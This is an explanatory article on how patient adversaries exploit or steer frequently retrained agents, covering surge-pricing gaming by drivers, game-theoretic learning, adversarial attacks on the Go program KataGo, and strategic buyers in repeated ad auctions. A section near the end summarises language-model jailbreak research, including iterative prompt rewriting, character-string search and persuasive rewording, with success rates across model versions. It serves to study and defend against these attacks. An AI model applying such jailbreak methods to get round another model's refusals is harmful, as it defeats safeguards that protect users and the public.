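# How adversaries manipulate agents that are frequently retrained

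## What it means to retrain an agent, and how others can influence it

An agent is a system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as a program that sets prices, filters email or plays poker. Many agents learn from their own interactions. Their developers record how people and other programs respond to them, train a new version on those records, and replace the old version with it. Anyone who deals with such an agent therefore has some influence over how later versions behave. Computer scientists and economists study what happens when a party uses that influence deliberately, accepting a loss now so that the next version of the agent serves it better. The retrained agent is called the *learner*, and the party that plans around its updates is called the *optimizer*.

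Uber drivers provide a simple example. Uber adds a surge fee when demand for rides exceeds the supply of drivers. *Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used interviews and forum posts to study how drivers cope with management by algorithm, and found that some of them game it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes how drivers log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on to collect the higher fares. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote in a post that the University of Warwick quoted when it announced the 2017 study.

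In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, described the same practice to a local television station. Youn (2019) reports in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* that they switched off their apps five minutes before a plane landed, waited for a surge of $10 to $19, and switched them back on. Uber replied that the behavior was not widespread and that the company had technical safeguards against it.

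Outsiders cannot easily tell how often drivers staged surges. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. In the evenings at Reagan National, fares surged repeatedly with no apparent relation to the number of passengers landing. Prices followed a similar pattern in several other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. These patterns suggest that drivers may have staged surges, but the researchers could not see how many drivers were online, and they do not conclude that drivers staged all of them.

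They also modeled two drivers competing for between one and two customers. A driver who logs off alone guarantees the other a customer at a higher fare and may end up with none. When demand and the surge fee are low, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both logged off. When demand is high, the risk of missing a customer shrinks and logging off is profitable for both. Uber responded to the reports from Washington by capping the surge fee. In the model, the cap works poorly, and it can backfire when riders are very sensitive to price, because a small fee drives fewer of them away.

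Surge pricing is a very rudimentary form of learning. The fee depends on current supply and demand, and the algorithm does not need to retain anything from one evening to the next. People can similarly influence a system that trains a model on past behavior, but the effects can last much longer.

### The retraining loop

Retraining is a loop in which the developer deploys a policy (a rule for choosing actions), collects data on what happens while the policy is in use, updates the policy on that data, and deploys the updated version.

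The difficulty is that the deployed policy affects the data. When an app predicts a quick trip on some road, more drivers take the road and the trip slows down. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple model of this feedback, with a video platform as the example. The time people spend watching a video depends partly on a stable signal *f*\*, such as the video's quality, and partly on the platform's own prediction *f*, because the platform gives more prominence to videos that it expects people to watch for longer. If the average watch time is α*f*\* + β*f*, then retraining on the latest data produces the new prediction

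*f*(next) = α*f*\* + β*f*(now).

When β is between −1 and 1, the influence of the old predictions fades and retraining settles at α*f*\*/(1 − β). If β = 0.5, this is twice what the stable signal alone would justify. When β is greater than 1, the predictions generally grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty for large ones.

Viewers in this model react to the current version without trying to mislead the platform, and β summarizes how strongly they react. An optimizer chooses its reaction based on how it will affect the next version, so the developer can't treat β as a fixed property of the audience.

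The *retraining frequency* is how often a policy trained on newer data replaces the deployed one. It is separate from the *learning rate*, which is how far a single update moves the policy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes updating a model from deploying it, because only deployment changes how people behave. In greedy deploy, the developer releases a new model after every example. In lazy deploy, the developer makes many updates before releasing the result. The size of each update is a separate choice in both. In the paper's experiments, greedy deploy worked better when the population reacted weakly to each release, and lazy deploy worked better when it reacted strongly.

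The retraining frequency determines how long an optimizer must wait before its behavior influences the deployed policy, and the learning rate affects how much behavior it takes to produce a given change. A spam filter might stay in place for months, while some developers of coding models release a new version every few hours.

### Exploiting a policy and manipulating its updates

Suppose a poker program folds too often when its opponent makes a large bet. An opponent who notices this existing flaw can win money by making large bets. Retraining may well help here, since the program's losses are evidence of what it is doing wrong.

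Now suppose the opponent folds to the program's bluffs for a month. The program's records show that bluffing works, so the next version bluffs more, and the opponent starts calling. In this case the opponent used retraining to create the flaw.

Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a spam filter. Let μ be the kind of email spammers send, θ the filter, and *R*(μ, θ) the spammers' loss, which is high when few people click. If the filter will stay in place for months, the spammers should choose the μ that minimizes *R*(μ, θ) for the current filter. But if the company retrains every couple of hours and the spammers revise their emails once a week, they should instead minimize *R*(μ, θ(μ)), where θ(μ) is the filter the company will train in response to the new emails. An email that easily gets past today's filter may be a bad choice if the next filter learns from it exactly what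 to block.

Manipulation requires more of the optimizer than exploitation does. The optimizer has to meet the learner repeatedly to benefit from the learner's changed behavior. It also needs some idea of how the learner turns data into behavior. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) make the strong assumption that the optimizer knows the learning algorithm, but the Uber drivers needed to know only that fares rise when drivers log off. The optimizer must also be willing to accept a loss now for a later gain. It may need to act with others as well. The Uber drivers had to coordinate because one driver logging off in a busy city would hardly change the price.

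### What patience can buy

A small game shows the benefit of this patience. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses it to explain the advantage of moving first. The optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays L | Learner plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
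| **Optimizer plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A player's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does. The learner's best response is L to U and R to D. The optimizer gets 1 more from U than from D whether the learner plays L or R. If they play once and choose simultaneously, the optimizer plays U, the learner expects this and plays L, and each gets 1.

The optimizer does better if it can commit to D first and let the learner see this, because the learner then answers with R and the optimizer gets 2. It does better still by committing to play U 49% of the time and D 51%. R is still the learner's best response, by a small margin, and the optimizer averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the mix approaches half and half, the average approaches 2.5. The limit of 2.5 is the optimizer's *Stackelberg value*, which is what a player earns per round by committing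 first to its best strategy while the other side best-responds.

Conitzer notes that merely promising to play D would not work, because the optimizer would gain by breaking the promise. With a learner, though, a record of past play can serve as a commitment. Consider a learner that always plays the action that would have earned the most in total so far, with ties going to R, a rule Hartline (2026) calls "follow the leader" in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. Suppose the optimizer has played U and the learner has played L for ten rounds. If the optimizer now switches to D, the learner keeps playing L for ten more rounds, until R's total catches up. The optimizer earns 0 instead of 1 in each of those rounds. From then on, the learner plays R and the optimizer earns 2 per round.

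A *myopic* optimizer, one that maximizes its present payoff, would never make the switch. A *forward-looking* optimizer also counts the effect on later rounds, and whether it switches depends on its *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a payoff for each round of waiting. A low γ can reflect impatience, or doubt about whether the optimizer will still be around to receive later payoffs. If play continues indefinitely, the switch loses (1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) and gains γ¹⁰/(1 − γ), so it is worthwhile when γ¹⁰ is greater than one half, or γ is above about 0.93. Against a learner that looks only at the most recent round, the loss lasts a single round and any γ above 0.5 is enough, so less patient opponents can steer the quicker learner. Haghtalab and colleagues argue more generally that the faster an algorithm acts on each piece of feedback, the more robust it has to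 be to misleading feedback.

Steering does not always leave the learner worse off in the long run. If the optimizer stays with D, the learner gets nothing for ten rounds and then 1 per round, as before. If the optimizer later switches to the 49–51 mix, the learner's average drops to about half that.

### Regret, and what it leaves out

The usual measure of a learner's performance is its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed action would have earned on the same history. Suppose the optimizer plays U in 40 rounds out of 100 and D in the other 60, while the learner always plays L. The learner earns 40 but would have earned 60 by always playing R, so its regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A *no-regret algorithm* is a learning rule whose regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other side does.

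Follow the leader fails this test. An optimizer that knows the rule can predict each move and alternate U and D so that the learner chooses wrongly every time. The learner then earns nothing, while either fixed action would have earned 1 in half of the rounds. Hartline shows that every deterministic rule has a comparable worst case, so no-regret algorithms must randomize. Exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, raises the probability of an action as its past payoffs add up. A higher learning rate makes the probabilities respond more sharply to payoffs, so the algorithm adapts faster but is easier to disturb. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a well-chosen learning rate, the expected regret is at most about 0.17 per round over 100 rounds and 0.017 over 10,000.

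Regret is measured on the same history, so it takes the other side's moves as given, while manipulation aims to change them. For example, if the optimizer plays U forever against a learner that plays L forever, the optimizer's own regret is zero, because D would have earned nothing on that history. Yet the optimizer could have earned 2 or more per round, since a different choice would have led the learner to play differently.

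### Exploitability

The game in the table is *general-sum*, meaning that some outcomes are better for both players than others. In a *zero-sum* game, such as two-player poker, whatever one side wins the other loses. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. Conitzer points out that in these games committing first to the best mixed strategy earns exactly this value, so an optimizer can earn more only if the other side plays badly.

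An agent's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent can win from it than from an agent that plays optimally. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) write it as the payoff of a best-responding adversary minus that adversary's value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. One who plays rock half of the time and each other move a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter. General-sum games have no value in this sense, so the natural benchmark is the optimizer's Stackelberg value.

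Always playing paper is itself a bad strategy, with an exploitability of 1. An agent that learns to exploit a flaw becomes exploitable in turn, and the flaw may not even be real, since the opponent may have played rock repeatedly as bait. How exploitable the agent becomes depends on how fully it exploits the flaw. Li and Huang tested this in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used as a research test bed, and found that a hedged response to one flawed opponent captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability of the full best response.

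Frequent retraining can therefore help or hurt the agent. It leaves less time for any one flaw to cost the agent money, but it also lets a patient opponent make a sacrifice and collect the reward sooner. The question is when retraining makes an agent less exploitable and when it mainly gives others a new way to manipulate it.

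## Where retraining makes an agent harder to exploit

The case for retraining is clearest in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an agent that never changes can lose to the same trick indefinitely. In *matching pennies*, the simplest such game, a learner and an optimizer each show heads or tails. The learner wins 1 point from the optimizer if the coins match and loses 1 point if they differ. A player who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability breaks even on average whatever the other does, so the value of the game is zero.

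### Matching pennies played three ways

Suppose the learner shows heads 60% of the time and the developer never retrains it. The optimizer can show tails every time, winning 60% of the rounds and losing 40%, for an average profit of 0.2 points per round for as long as they play.

Retraining can stop an optimizer from exploiting a fixed bias, but it can also make the learner's moves predictable. Suppose the developer now follows the follow-the-leader rule again, updating the learner after every round to play the best response to everything the optimizer has shown so far. If the optimizer keeps showing tails, the learner switches to tails after one round and wins from then on. But an optimizer that knows the rule can keep the same tally and work out the learner's next move. Suppose ties go to heads. The learner opens with heads and the optimizer shows tails. Tails now leads, so the learner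 shows tails and the optimizer shows heads. That evens the count, so the learner returns to heads and the cycle repeats. The optimizer wins a point in every round, five times what it won from the biased player.

Hartline shows that every deterministic rule has this weakness, so breaking ties differently would not help. Whenever the learner picks the wrong action, the other one is right, so over *n* rounds the better of the two fixed actions would have been right at least *n*/2 times.

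A randomized no-regret learner, such as one that uses exponential weights, picks a side at random each round, with higher odds for the side that has done better so far. The optimizer may know the rule and even the exact probabilities, but it can't know which side the learner will pick. Over the whole contest, the optimizer must show one side at least half of the time, and a learner that had always shown that side would have at least broken even. The learner's losses therefore cannot exceed its regret.

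Hartline's bound on the expected regret per round is 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*), where *h* is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, *k* is the number of actions and *n* is the number of rounds. Here *h* and *k* are both 2, so the optimizer can win at most 0.33 points per round over 100 rounds, 0.033 over 10,000 and 0.0033 over a million. The bound takes about 280 rounds to drop below the 0.2 points per round that the biased player loses, so the optimizer can still make some profit in a short contest.

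The learner also has to keep drawing new random numbers. Hartline analyzes a variant of follow the leader that gives each action a random head start. If the learner draws the head starts only once, before play begins, the bound holds only against opponents whose moves are fixed in advance. An opponent that watches the play may be able to infer the head starts and then predict the learner's actions. If the learner draws new head starts every round, the bound holds against this kind of opponent too.

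### Why the guarantee holds

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove the same result for every constant-sum game (one where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number *C*). *V* is the value of the game to the optimizer, and *T* is the number of rounds.

1. After the last round, count how often the optimizer played each action. These frequencies amount to a mixed strategy.
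2. No mixed strategy guarantees the optimizer more than *V* per round. The learner therefore had some fixed action that would have held the optimizer to *V* or less on average, and would have earned the learner at least *C* − *V*.
3. Because the learner has no regret, it really did earn at least (*C* − *V*)*T*, minus a term that grows more slowly than *T*.
4. The two players together earned *CT*. The optimizer got the remainder, which is at most *VT* plus the same slow-growing term. Per round, that extra term shrinks toward zero.

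The argument makes no assumption about how the optimizer chose its actions, so the limit holds even if the optimizer knows the algorithm, plans thousands of rounds ahead and loses on purpose as bait. But the last step requires the payoffs to add up to a constant. In other games, the learner can have no regret while the optimizer earns more than its Stackelberg value.

### A flaw in a superhuman Go program

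A learner in matching pennies has to track only two fixed actions. In the board game Go, the equivalent of a fixed action is a complete plan for the game, and with roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, there are too many plans for any program to keep a running score for each. Strong Go programs instead learn by playing against themselves. Idealized versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that nobody can exploit, so one might expect a program far better than any human to be nearly unexploitable.

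In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict how KataGo would reply. KataGo learned nothing from these games, so the adversary exploited a fixed policy and could not manipulate KataGo's updates.

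The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. When they repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary learned a different attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

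Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the ring attack. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying its games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, the bot has the advantage. The Korean journalist 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. The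 head start was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

### Retraining against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained network, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same attack.

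Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked two later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table shows how each network did at 4,096 visits against a ring attack trained after the network's developers had last updated its defenses. A GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

| KataGo network | New attack's win rate | Extra training for the attack (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
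| June 2022, no defense | 97% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 |

Retraining worked well against any attack the developers had examples of. After they added positions from the December 2023 ring attack to the training data, the attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues had found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and that attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. But the researchers could still train a new attack each time.

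Each later adversary built on an earlier one, so the falling figures in the last column do not show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the December 2023 attack took longer because of a drawn-out training schedule and an unlucky choice of strategy. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the top programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He did not report a test of this method against a recent network.

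### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers never devoted more than a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games to these positions. Tseng and colleagues went much further, retraining the 2022 network with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When its results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary against it, and they repeated this process nine times. In each round, the adversary first played KataGo at few visits and moved up to more visits once it was winning enough games, usually 75%. The last column shows how far it got.

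| Round | Defense (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In every round, the network soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also kept beating the adversaries from all earlier rounds. One likely reason is that its training data still included games from every previous round, though the researchers had not planned this.

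Tseng and colleagues doubt that the network was becoming robust in rounds 5 to 8, even though the adversaries made little progress in those rounds, because the final adversary could beat the networks from those rounds too. It won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. They also trained an adversary that had never played against the intermediate networks. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the network.

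The defense did make the network harder to exploit. That separate adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original ring attack had won 97% against the undefended network. But retraining also made the network weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

All nine adversaries used ring attacks, which differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop the others, but the network seems to have learned each variation more or less separately.

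These results are compatible with the theorem, which covers a learner that keeps updating while its opponent plays. Tseng and colleagues froze each network before attacking it, so the adversary could practice against a fixed player for as long as its computing budget allowed, as in the first version of matching pennies. The defense could do better if the developer kept retraining. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defenses. If a developer can fix a weakness with so much less computing than the attacker needed to find it, frequent retraining leaves the attacker less time to exploit it, provided that the losing games reach the training data. Tseng and colleagues suggest future work on defenses that update during an attack.

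They also tested whether a different kind of neural network would remove the flaw. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patterns and so might have trouble recognizing a large ring. A program based on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success by combining the two designs, which lowered the attack probability from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 recorded games, so the adversary could not adapt to the new design.

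Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. These methods generally produced agents harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but every agent eventually lost more than half of its games to a newly trained opponent.

### Language models, and updates that reopen old weaknesses

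Developers of language models face a similar contest over *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce material it is supposed to refuse. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. One standard attack, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal, succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original model and 7.2% against the trained defender. Another attack searches for effective strings of characters, many of them unreadable. Its success rate fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The attacking model from the joint training succeeded 11.3% of the time, but the defender had already been trained against it. That result doesn't show how well the defender would resist an adversary trained after the defense was finished, which is the kind that did the damage in Go.

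Training a model on known jailbreaks can also help it resist unfamiliar ones. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that fine-tuning older models on benchmark data reduced successful attacks by an average of 27.9% on the benchmark and 26.1% on a new set of prompts that the models were unlikely to have seen. Newer models were generally more robust, but attacks on two of them, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B, still succeeded up to 63% of the time.

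A new version can also be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using another language model to write the attacks. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. Across the two types of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. The rate for the third model, Opus 4.8, was 5.76%.

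Most of the increase came from the simplest attack, a single persuasive rewording of the request, whose success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. On requests that endanger children, however, the same update reduced the success rate of a more elaborate attack, which tries many prompts and keeps the promising ones, from 10.17% to 5.49%.

Part of the overall difference arises because Fable 5 did not reply to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts each model answered, the elaborate attack succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.5%). Franco also used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1, and therefore considers the direction of the change better supported than its size.

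Franco tested the models from the outside and so could not determine what in the update caused the loss. A customer could not have predicted it from the version number or from scores on capability tests. Franco recommends testing every new version separately for each category of harm, since a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

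## Buyers who bid low to teach a seller low prices

A no-regret learner is safe in matching pennies because it wins whatever the optimizer loses, but in trade both sides can lose at once. When a buyer who would pay 80 cents for something refuses a price of 50 cents, the seller misses a sale and the buyer misses a gain of 30 cents. A buyer who deals with the same seller every day may refuse anyway, because a seller that learns from refusals will lower its price.

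Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied this problem with online advertising in mind. When someone opens a web page, its publisher can offer the advertising space on an *ad exchange*, which runs an automatic auction among advertisers. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays either the second-highest bid or the *reserve price* (the lowest price the seller will accept), whichever is higher. In a single second-price auction, advertisers do best to bid what the space is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

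Many of these auctions attract only one bidder. That advertiser pays the reserve price if it wins, so the reserve is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Since the same advertiser may want thousands of ad spaces a day, the seller gets plenty of data for learning what to charge, and the advertiser has many chances to influence that data.

### Why low regret is the wrong goal

In the simplest version of the model, a seller offers a buyer an ad space in each of *T* rounds. Each space is worth *v* to the buyer, a number between 0 and 1 that the seller does not know. In each round the seller posts a price *p*. If the buyer accepts, the seller earns *p* and the buyer earns *v* − *p*. If the buyer refuses, both earn nothing. The seller is the learner and announces in advance a rule for setting prices based on the buyer's earlier answers. The buyer is the optimizer and chooses the plan that earns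 it the most under that rule.

A *truthful* buyer accepts every price up to *v*. Against such a buyer, a no-regret algorithm soon posts prices close to *v*. But if a buyer whose value is 0.8 refuses every price above 0.01, higher prices earn nothing and the algorithm settles near 0.01. Its regret is low because 0.01 was the best fixed price given those answers.

Amin and colleagues point out that an algorithm with lower regret is misled sooner. Each round in which the seller asks for more than 0.01 adds to its regret, so an algorithm that keeps regret low has to give up on high prices quickly. A stricter measure called policy regret, which allows for opponents who react to the learner, does not solve the problem, because this buyer applies the same cutoff in every round regardless of what the seller does.

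They therefore propose *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what it would have earned by posting the best fixed price to a truthful buyer. When the buyer's value is fixed, this is *Tv* minus the seller's revenue. The benchmark is realistic in that a buyer gains nothing by refusing a price that will never change, so a seller that knew *v* could charge almost that much in every round.

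Earlier research on how sellers learn prices mostly assumed that a new buyer arrived each round. Refusing a good price would then only lower the price for somebody else, so buyers had no reason to refuse.

### A price that halves after every refusal

Suppose the buyer's value is 0.8 and there are 100 rounds. The seller starts at a price of 1, halves it after each refusal, and keeps it fixed once the buyer accepts. A truthful buyer refuses 1, then buys at 0.5 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. The seller earns 49.5 and the buyer earns 29.7.

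A patient buyer, who cares as much about the last round as the first, can do much better. Refusing a second time costs it a purchase worth 0.3 but saves 0.25 in each of the remaining 98 rounds. Later refusals save less and less. The sixth cuts the price from 1/32 to 1/64, which saves 1.47 in total and costs about 0.77. A seventh would save 0.73 and cost 0.78. The buyer therefore refuses six times and then pays 1/64 in each of the remaining 94 rounds. It earns 73.7, and the seller earns about 1.47.

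The seller could have earned 80 by charging 0.8 throughout, so its strategic regret is 78.5. Its ordinary regret is only 0.09, because the best fixed price would have earned 1.56 from a buyer who accepts nothing above 1/64.

Now suppose the buyer has a discount factor of 0.5, so each round matters half as much to it as the one before. Refusing a second time still costs 0.3 immediately and saves 0.25 in every later round. But all the later rounds together count for only about as much as one present round (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …), so the total saving is worth about 0.25, which is less than the 0.3 it costs. The buyer therefore refuses only once, as a truthful buyer would.

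Amin and colleagues measure patience by the *buyer's horizon*, the sum of the discount factors over all rounds:

*H* = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(*T* − 1).

The buyer acts as if it had roughly this many full-value rounds ahead of it. In the halving example, the buyer's best plan depends on its horizon as follows.

| Discount factor | Buyer's horizon | Refusals | Final price | Seller's revenue | Strategic regret |
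|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 49.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 24.5 | 55.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 0.125 | 12.1 | 67.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 4 | 0.063 | 6.0 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 0.016 | 1.5 | 78.5 |

Only the buyer in this model values future gains less than immediate ones. Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are in practice less willing to wait than sellers. A shop that wants to reach people who have just looked at its products has to do so soon, and an advertisement for a film is worth little long after the film's release.

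### What the seller can guarantee

Halving the price after each refusal rewards buyers too much for refusing. The *Monotone* algorithm of Amin and colleagues works the same way but multiplies the price by √*T* / (1 + √*T*) instead, where *T* is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by only about 1%.

A buyer with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.5 refuses 24 times, once more than a truthful buyer would, and the seller earns about 7,857 out of a possible 8,000. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.99, it refuses 92 times, until the price has fallen to about 0.40, and the seller earns only 3,967. This buyer refuses for longer because each 1% price cut applies to the equivalent of 100 future rounds, which makes the cut worth a missed purchase.

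The strategic regret of Monotone is at most

√*T* (4*vH* + 2*v* ln(1/*v*)) + *v*.

For the less patient buyer, the bound on the seller's loss is about 677 over 10,000 rounds, or 8.5% of the possible revenue, and less than 1% over a million rounds. For the buyer with a discount factor of 0.99, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 32,000, four times the possible revenue, so it guarantees nothing. The loss per round is guaranteed to approach zero only if the buyer's horizon grows more slowly than √*T*.

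Some loss is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that for every pricing rule, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least *H*/12. This is because a buyer who values the ads highly can always copy a buyer who values them less. To discourage copying, the seller has to leave the high-value buyer at least as much profit as copying would bring. A seller has the same problem when it makes a single sale to a buyer whose value it doesn't know. The proof turns the repeated game into one such sale, weighting each round by the buyer's discount factor, and shows that the same limits apply to both.

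With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of *H*/12 is only about 8, which hardly matters over 10,000 rounds. But if the buyer does not discount at all, *H* equals *T*, and the seller can lose an average of at least 1/12 per round under any learning rule, however long they trade.

This holds even though the seller can easily find out the buyer's value. If the seller posts random prices that don't depend on the buyer's answers, the buyer has no reason to lie, and the answers soon reveal *v*. But if the seller is going to use the answers to set later prices, a patient buyer will give different answers.

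### Making false refusals expensive

The guarantee for Monotone is far from the unavoidable loss of *H*/12. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) showed in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that part of this gap comes from lowering the price step by step. Any rule that starts high, lowers its price until the buyer accepts and then stays there can lose at least ¼√(*T* − √*T*), even to a truthful buyer. Large steps may take the price well below the buyer's value, and small steps waste rounds on prices that are too high.

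Binary search finds a truthful buyer's value much faster. It starts at a price of 0.5 and keeps halving the range of possible values. But a buyer who would pay nearly 1 can easily mislead it by refusing the opening price, and the seller will then never ask for more than 0.5.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina's solution starts from a fast search method that Kleinberg and Leighton published in 2003 for truthful buyers. The seller raises its price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and begins a new phase with smaller steps. The first phase uses steps of 1/2, and each later phase squares the step size, giving 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. A buyer whose value is 0.8 accepts 0.5 and refuses 1, accepts 0.75 and refuses 1, and then refuses 0.8125. After a fourth refusal, the seller knows the value to within 0.004. Because the steps shrink so quickly, five phases are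 enough for 10,000 rounds, and a truthful buyer refuses at most once in each phase.

To deter lying, the seller adds a penalty. Whenever the buyer refuses a price, the seller offers the same price for *r* rounds before moving on, in effect delaying its own update. A buyer who wants a lower price then has to give up *r* purchases to get it, and an impatient buyer cares much less about a lower price that arrives so late.

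Suppose the buyer's discount factor is 0.9. If the seller repeats a refused price 75 times, the buyer gains nothing by refusing a price more than about 0.0035 below what the item is worth to the buyer. If the seller repeats it only ten times, the analysis puts no useful limit on how much the buyer might lie. Repeating prices also costs the seller sales when the buyer refuses honestly. With 75 repeats, five honest refusals cost up to 300 in lost sales over 10,000 rounds, out of a possible 8,000.

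The new rule guarantees a total loss of at most about 340, compared with about 3,240 under the original bound for Monotone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Mohri and Muñoz Medina also prove a better bound for Monotone when the seller knows the discount factor. The new rule's advantage is clearer over longer periods, because its loss grows roughly in proportion to *H* × log *T* × log log *T*, whereas any falling-price rule can lose an amount that grows with √*T*.

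The seller needs to know roughly how patient the buyer could be. If it chooses 75 repetitions because it expects a discount factor of 0.9, but the buyer's is 0.99, the guarantee is useless. In simulations, Mohri and Muñoz Medina's rule did far better than Monotone even when they set *r* to log *T*, ignoring the discount factor. However, each simulated buyer picked a false value and behaved as if it were true. A real buyer could choose a more complicated plan.

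### Returning to a refused price

Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, considers a seller that does not know how many rounds to expect, as is usual on an ad exchange. Drutsa describes an earlier result showing that if this seller never asks for less than an accepted price or more than a refused one, its average loss cannot vanish, even if it repeats refused prices as a penalty. To make the average loss vanish, the seller has to be willing to disbelieve a refusal and later ask for more.

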